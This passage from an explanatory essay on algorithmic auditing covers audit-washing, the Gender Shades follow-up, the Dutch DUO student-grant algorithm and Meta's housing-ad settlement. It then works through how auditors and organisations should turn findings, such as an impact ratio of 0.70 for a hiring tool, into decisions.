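Journalists also have an unusual check on their work. One told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that the newsroom gives its methods, data and code to the company it has investigated, which has "a really big incentive to find something wrong". The journalist can correct any mistakes the company finds, and the story is stronger if it finds none. A hired auditor's client has no such incentive to look for mistakes in a favourable report.

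The work carries legal risks. Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI served subpoenas on civil society groups. In the United States, a federal judge ruled in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that merely breaking a consumer website's terms of service is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The ruling helped researchers who create test accounts to look for discrimination, but the journalist in the field scan said courts remained divided and the law still posed a risk. A company can also sue for breach of contract or close the accounts.

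Raji, Xu and colleagues suggest linking legal protection to professional standards. Approved auditors would be immune from liability under set conditions, and would lose their approval if they sold a company's data or ignored privacy rules. They want approval to be open to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups as well as academics, who may prefer new questions over ones that matter to the people affected. The weakness is that somebody has to grant the approval, and an investigator without it may be the one most worth protecting. A law that protected certain conduct, such as testing a public system in good faith without collecting private data, would also cover unapproved investigators.

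### Audit-washing

A company can also use an audit to make a bad system look respectable. In their German Marshall Fund paper, Goodman and Trehu call this audit-washing, by analogy with greenwashing. In one example, Google submitted an outside privacy assessment that suggested perfect compliance, although courts had ruled against the company several times during the period the assessment covered. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) describes a similar danger in New York's hiring law, because auditors have an incentive to meet only the law's minimum rules on independence, whether or not those rules are good enough.

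Companies can use even a method designed by critics in this way. Clearview AI advertised that its software was 100 per cent accurate for all demographic groups according to a test method of the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. Clearview also faced objections unrelated to accuracy, including legal action in several places over how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

The deeper criticism is that auditing a system takes for granted that it should exist. Suppose a tool scores applicants' honesty from their facial expressions. It might pass women and men at the same rate without measuring honesty at all. An auditor who certified its impact ratio would be helping to sell it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argues further that audits risk entrenching the industry's power, put the main burden of accountability on those with the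 fewest resources, and draw attention away from structural responses, which might include banning a product. In September 2026 its co-director Amba Kak called for "a structure that doesn't rely on this industry's permission", though she was speaking about AI regulation in general.

Goodman and Trehu accept much of this but still want audits if the law specifies who conducts them, what they cover, why they are done and what standard they use. Their example is a bill in Washington, DC, that would have banned discrimination by algorithms and required companies to audit themselves for it and report to the attorney general. The audits would have supported the ban, not been a substitute for it.

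This answers the objection about weak audits better than the one about systems that should not exist. An auditor can help with the second objection by testing whether the honesty score predicts anything before testing whether it is fair. Legislators should decide whether employers may judge people by their faces at all, but they may need an auditor's evidence to do so. Audits have sometimes helped stop a use of AI instead of excusing it. After outside researchers exposed errors in facial recognition, several large companies stopped selling it to the police, at least for a time.

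## How should audit findings enter decisions?

After exposing errors in commercial face-analysis software, researchers went back and measured whether the products had improved, which auditors of AI seldom do.

### Do audits change what companies do?

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) found that commercial programs from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) for classifying faces by gender worked worst for darker-skinned women. The researchers sent their results to the companies privately in December 2017 and published them, with the companies' names, in February 2018. They took this procedure from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually give the maker time to repair it before revealing it.

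Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the gap between each program's error rates for its worst-served and best-served groups, in percentage points:

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
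| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |

All three companies named in the audit released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about 190. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Overall error also fell, so the companies did not narrow the gap by making their products worse for men.

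The comparison provides only limited evidence that naming a company makes it improve. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The researchers also did not choose the companies at random, and they added Amazon after learning that police forces used its software. The named companies might have been planning updates anyway. Still, IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, which is fairly good evidence that it influenced them.

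The improvement was also narrow. In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs from most of the industry on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones.

IBM's repairs also had problems. To make its training data more diverse, the company collected photographs of faces from the website Flickr without the consent of the people in them. IBM also reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the follow-up audit found 16.97 per cent. IBM had counted only cases in which its program was at least 99 per cent confident.

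Few other audits have had a follow-up like this. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, looked for consequences more broadly, in 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022 and in work by journalists, campaign groups, governments, law firms and consultancies. They found that only some audits lead to a result such as a redesign, a fine or a ban, and that few academics demanded a specific change. Among the academic studies of products, models and algorithms, 32.5 per cent mentioned bias in the abstract and only 14 per cent mentioned accountability.

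Journalists' investigations had the most visible effects. They helped end the use of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Campaigners also had successes, mostly in court. The American Civil Liberties Union, for example, won an injunction against an algorithm's cuts to welfare payments for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho. The effects of consultancies' audits were mostly unclear.

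According to Birhane and colleagues, audit findings are more likely to affect decisions if the auditor names a specific target, asks for specific changes, communicates the results well and works with the people affected. These choices seem to matter more than whether the audit takes place before or after release. Auditors with a contract and early access can still fail to persuade managers to act.

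This advice is useful, but the review can't show how often a given kind of audit succeeds. Outside universities, the researchers picked well-known organisations, some of them known for their successes. Academic audits may also take years to have an effect.

### The Dutch student-grant algorithm

Dutch students who live away from home get a higher grant, and some claim it while living with their parents. From 2012 to 2023 the student finance agency, DUO, used a simple algorithm to help choose whom to check. Students got more risk points if they were young, took vocational courses or lived close to their parents. Officials picked names from the resulting list, and inspectors visited the students' homes. If DUO concluded that a student had cheated, it reclaimed the money and could add a fine. The algorithm scored more than 350,000 students, according to *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling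 Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025).

In June 2023 the broadcaster NOS and the investigative website Investico reported on 376 cases from 32 lawyers who had represented accused students. DutchNews.nl (2023) reports that 97 per cent of the cases involved students with ethnic minority roots. Students who hire lawyers are not a random sample, so this figure did not prove that DUO's checks were biased, but it was high enough to warrant an explanation. The education minister, Robbert Dijkgraaf, stopped the risk-based selection at once. He later told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that he had ordered an outside investigation partly at its request.

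The accounting firm PwC examined the whole process for the ministry, while the non-profit group Algorithm Audit studied the algorithm for DUO. At first they had no data on students' backgrounds, so PwC could conclude only that DUO had probably checked people in neighbourhoods with many migrants more often than the risk profile would explain. Statistics Netherlands later supplied group totals, which let Algorithm Audit compare students directly.

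The Dutch Ministry of Education (2024) reported that the algorithm labelled students with a non-European migration background high-risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Officials then picked them for a home visit six times as often. An auditor who examined only the algorithm would have missed much of the problem. The investigators found no sign that individual officials had discriminated deliberately. The officials' work instructions may have contributed to the disparity, for instance by exempting student residences from visits.

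Random samples of students that DUO checked in 2014 and 2017 showed that age and type of education did not predict misuse well enough to justify using them as risk factors. Distance from parents had some predictive value, but only at certain distances and only for students in higher education. The risk-based checks could not have revealed this, because they left out most of the students whom the algorithm rated low-risk.

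| Date | Consequence |
|---|---|
| June 2023 | The minister stops the risk-based selection, and DUO starts choosing students at random |
| March 2024 | The government apologises for indirect discrimination |
| October 2024 | A court excludes the evidence against one student because the selection was discriminatory |
| November 2024 | The government decides to reverse every penalty since 2012, for about 10,000 students |
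| September 2025 | DUO starts paying refunds |
| April 2026 | The state accepts liability and announces a scheme for damages |

In November 2024 the government set aside €61 million, of which €47 million was for refunding fines and reclaimed grants and €14 million was for carrying out the refunds. None of it was for damages, although people often call it compensation. The Dutch Ministry of Education (2026) expects the damages, which came later, to cost another €80 million, about half of it for administration. It is offering €2,000 plus interest to each student whom DUO penalised and €500 to about 12,000 others who only had a home visit. Altogether, about €54 million of the €141 million will go on administration. DUO expects to finish the refunds in 2028 and the damages in 2030.

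The long delay made it harder to compensate students. DUO visited up to 4,000 students while trying out the method between 2009 and 2012. It cannot reliably identify them now, so they have to come forward themselves. The government will also refund students who did cheat, because it has no lawful evidence against them.

The audits were only one cause of these consequences. Journalists made the problem public, and a minister had the power to stop the selection before any auditor had started work. The auditors then found indirect discrimination that the risk factors did not justify. Once a court had excluded evidence on those grounds, the government expected to lose the roughly 80 pending cases. It was also cheaper to reverse all the decisions than to wait for each student to request it.

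The ministry and DUO could have acted much sooner, and the ministry accepts that they had not done enough about earlier warnings. DUO lost a quarter of the court cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students discriminated against by DUO to receive compensation*. It had revised its guidelines for inspectors in response to judges' criticism of particular visits, but had not properly evaluated how it chose whom to visit.

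### Meta's housing advertisements

Meta, which owns Facebook, had much less freedom to decide how to respond. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued it, alleging that its system for delivering housing advertisements discriminated against users in violation of the Fair Housing Act. The two sides settled within a week (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *DOJ Provides Settlement Update With Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices*, 2023). Birhane and colleagues credit audits by the news organisations ProPublica and The Markup with helping to inspire the settlement.

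An advertiser on Facebook chooses an eligible audience, such as adults in a certain city, but Meta's software decides which of those people see the advertisement. Under the settlement, Meta built a system that compares the people who have seen a housing advertisement with everyone eligible to see it. If the two groups differ too much by sex or by estimated race or ethnicity, the system adjusts the delivery.

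The Justice Department (2023) and Meta agreed on numerical targets in January 2023. By 31 December of that year, Meta had to reduce the variance for sex to 10 per cent or less in 91.7 per cent of the housing advertisements covered, and it had a separate target for race and ethnicity. The variance is the share of the audience that saw an advertisement that would have to change for it to match the eligible audience. If women make up 50 per cent of the eligible audience and 58 per cent of those who saw the advertisement, the variance is 8 per cent, which is within the limit.

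Law Street Media reported that Meta had to meet three deadlines in 2023 and that the parties chose the consultancy Guidehouse as an outside reviewer. The settlement placed Meta under court oversight until 27 June 2026 and required it to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing advertisements.

In this case, findings led to action because a law already banned the conduct and a court could enforce the settlement. The targets then made it hard to dispute whether Meta had done enough. If Meta had only promised to "reduce bias", it and the Justice Department would have had to argue about that at every deadline.

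Guidehouse, the reviewer, had more limited access. It did not have detailed delivery data for the last four months of 2023, so it used totals that Meta had calculated for each advertisement and created artificial data to supplement them. It could check Meta's method and arithmetic but was less able to establish whether the underlying records were complete.

The target also takes the advertiser's chosen audience as given. If a landlord advertises only in a suburb where nearly everyone is white, the variance can be zero even though hardly any Black users see the advertisement.

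### From a finding to a decision

In both cases, politics or litigation determined the consequences after the harm had occurred. An organisation that uses AI can decide most of the consequences before an audit begins, when nobody knows the result. If an employer decides what an impact ratio of 0.70 means only after seeing it, the managers who bought the tool will probably find reasons to consider it acceptable.

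The auditor should grade each finding by severity and certainty, and keep the two grades separate. Severity depends on how badly the problem could hurt people, how many it affects and whether anyone can undo the harm. Certainty depends on the strength of the evidence. With a single combined grade, a possible disaster with weak evidence and a trivial fault with strong evidence might both come out as "medium", though they call for different responses:

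| | Weak evidence | Strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Protect people now and collect more evidence by a set date | Stop using the system until a retest shows that the repair worked |
| Minor harm | Record the problem and check it at the next audit | Repair it by a set date while use continues |

Every finding also needs a named person who must respond to it. For serious findings, that person must be able to stop the system without permission from the people who bought or built it. The Dutch minister had that power and used it within days of the press reports. An ethics officer who can only recommend a pause would first have to persuade someone else, who may have sales targets to meet.

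Deadlines work best if use of the system stops automatically when the owner has not shown in time that the repair works. Otherwise, the system keeps running by default during any delay. An owner who needs more time can ask the board for an extension but must give reasons, which the board records.

The auditor, or someone else who did not make the repair, should run the retest. The retest should use the original measure, because IBM's figures show how much a company can improve its result by changing the measure. It should also use data the repair team has not seen, and check whether the repair has harmed anyone else.

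Different readers need different reports. The board should get all the findings and the decision on each. The regulator needs the serious findings, the deadlines and the results of retests. (The largest online platforms in the EU already have to publish their response to each recommendation.) People whom the system may have harmed need to know what went wrong, whether it could have affected them and how to have their case reopened. The organisation can tell them this only if it can still reach them. The Dutch minister sent personal apologies to only about 5,000 students, because DUO could no longer use its data on the others.

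The organisation should decide in advance which events would make the audit out of date. For the hiring tool, these might be a new version, a different cut-off score, use for a new kind of job, a marked change in who applies, or a cluster of similar complaints. The audit should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, even if nothing seems to have changed.

The Dutch government has adopted part of this approach. It has promised to test any new risk algorithm for student grants periodically. An outside body will also review the new process before DUO starts using it, according to the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Stand van de Uitvoering* (2026). However, DUO still lacked enough reliable data from past checks to validate a new algorithm. An organisation that wants to retest a system needs to start collecting suitable data, including random samples, long beforehand.

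Organisations often lack data on ethnicity, which makes regular checks harder. Holstege and colleagues tried a method that does not need such data. Their software repeatedly divides people into groups with similar characteristics to find one that the algorithm labels high-risk unusually often. It then tests whether the difference could be due to chance, using data on people left out of the search. In DUO's records, the group that stood out contained many vocational students who lived near their parents, which matched the pattern in the data on migration background.

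The result is less impressive than it sounds, because the algorithm gave extra points for those characteristics. The method can still help a monitoring team decide where to look. Holstege and colleagues present it as a starting point for human experts, who must decide whether a difference amounts to discrimination.

### The hiring tool with a ratio of 0.70

The hiring tool shows how such a rule would work. Suppose the employer's policy requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 each year and treats any breach as serious, because rejected applicants lose a chance of a job and seldom find out why. The policy counts the evidence as strong if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio is below 1, meaning that chance is not a credible explanation for the gap. The two samples from the earlier example then lead to different decisions:

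| | 500 applicants | 2,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Men who passed | 120 of 400 | 480 of 1,600 |
| Women who passed | 21 of 100 | 84 of 400 |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.47 to 1.05 | 0.57 to 0.86 |
| Grade | Serious, weak evidence | Serious, strong evidence |
| Decision on the tool | It may no longer reject anyone by itself | Stop using it |
| Decision on past applicants | Tell them they can ask for a second reading | Re-read every rejected application |
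| Deadline | 30 days for further tests | 60 days for a repair and a retest |

The employer has breached its policy in both cases, but the policy does not require the same response to both breaches.

With 500 applicants, a recruiter reads every application that the tool would have rejected. There were 359 rejections last year, so at five minutes each this takes about 30 hours a year. The tool may or may not be fair, and this small amount of work protects applicants without making the employer abandon it.

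Waiting for more applicants would take too long. If the tool's true pass rates are 30 per cent for men and 21 per cent for women, the auditor would need about 1,200 applicants to have an 80 per cent chance of a statistically significant result, and gathering that many would take almost two and a half years.

The auditor can get evidence within days by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in signs of the applicant's sex. If the tool scores the women lower, the evidence becomes strong and the employer stops using the tool. If it does not, the tool might still disadvantage women by penalising career breaks, which are more common among women and would not differ within these pairs. In that case, the recruiter keeps reading the rejections, and the auditor asks the vendor for pooled results from its other clients.

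With 2,000 applicants, the head of recruitment switches the tool off and recruiters take over the screening. They also re-read all 1,436 rejected applications, which takes about 120 hours. They include the men's because re-reading only the women's would give women a second chance on the basis of their sex. The employer contacts anyone who should have had an interview and considers them for the next suitable vacancy.

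Meanwhile, the vendor looks for the cause. Suppose it finds that the tool deducts points for career breaks, and it removes the deduction. It could not instead give women a lower cut-off, because American law has banned different cut-offs for women and men in employment tests since 1991. The auditor then runs the new version on stored applications that the vendor did not use to make the repair.

The retest also needs a large enough sample. If the repaired tool passed 30 per cent of both sexes, the ratio of their pass rates would be 1. With 1,600 men and 400 women, the confidence interval would run from about 0.85 to 1.18, so the auditor could be confident that the underlying ratio was above 0.80. With 400 men and 100 women, the interval would run from about 0.72 to 1.40, so the same result would not prove that the repair had worked, because the underlying ratio could still be below 0.80.

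A small employer therefore can't get that level of proof from its own records. It could accept weaker evidence for a limited period and keep a recruiter reading the rejected applications, or it could require the vendor to pool results from many clients and have an outside auditor check them. A vendor with 20 clients of this size would have data on 10,000 applicants a year.

The vendor might instead show that the gap comes from a genuine job requirement, such as a professional licence that fewer of the female applicants hold. The employer may then have a good reason to keep the requirement, but the ratio of 0.70 still breaches the policy. The board should decide whether to grant an exception, and should record its reasons and the date any exception expires.

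### Narrow audits, guarded staff and other people's risks

Fixed consequences give companies a reason to want narrow audits. If an employer must stop using a tool when a ratio falls below 0.80, it may prefer an auditor who compares only women with men and doesn't check results for Black women or older applicants. The effects of Gender Shades and the Meta settlement were about as narrow as what each measured. Megvii, Microsoft and IBM improved at classifying gender while much of the industry still did badly at matching faces, and Meta's targets applied only to housing advertisements and covered only sex and estimated race or ethnicity.

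The remedy is to have someone other than the company set the audit's minimum scope. A regulator or standards body could list the groups and uses that every audit of a hiring tool must cover. Auditors should also be free to report problems that no criterion covers. These findings would not automatically switch off the tool, but its owner would have to answer them in writing within a month. Leaving the consequences open does not guarantee a more useful audit either. Birhane and colleagues note, for example, that critics considered HireVue's audit too general to support any specific demand.

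Publication may also discourage engineers from telling auditors about tests that went badly. This matters because staff often know about problems that don't appear in any log. Most of the risk comes from publishing what individuals said, which outsiders rarely need. The employer can publish the criteria, figures, decision and deadline while keeping interview notes and engineers' names confidential. It can also have a short period to start repairs before publication, as the companies in Gender Shades did.

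Some staff will still be guarded, because even a bare published figure can embarrass their team or help a plaintiff. The alternative is to keep the whole audit private, but there is little evidence that private audits change much. Birhane and colleagues could not establish what most commercial audits had achieved, partly because the firms disclosed so little. Those audits may have done some good, but outsiders, including rejected applicants, can't tell.

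The hardest problem is that the board may accept a risk that other people bear. If the employer's directors learn that the tool disadvantages women, they might weigh 120 hours of recruiters' time against a small chance of a lawsuit and decide to keep using it. They would have followed a careful procedure, with a named owner and a recorded decision, but the women would be no better off. Board reviews at frontier developers have the same weakness, because most of the people at risk are outside the company.

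A board should be free to accept risks to the company's own money, but not serious risks to outsiders. Decisions about those risks should be subject to limits that the board cannot waive, or require approval from a regulator that answers to the public. Where there is no such regulator, the board should at least publish its reasons and give the people affected time to object before the decision takes effect. This will not stop every bad decision, but it gives courts, journalists and campaigners something specific to challenge.

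People also need help to use these rights. Some of the Dutch students doubted that DUO could fairly judge claims for damages against itself. The government left DUO in charge, mainly because DUO was already handling the refunds, but reserved €4 million for independent legal support. The employer could offer independent help on a smaller scale by paying an outside recruiter to re-read the application of anyone who disputes a rejection.
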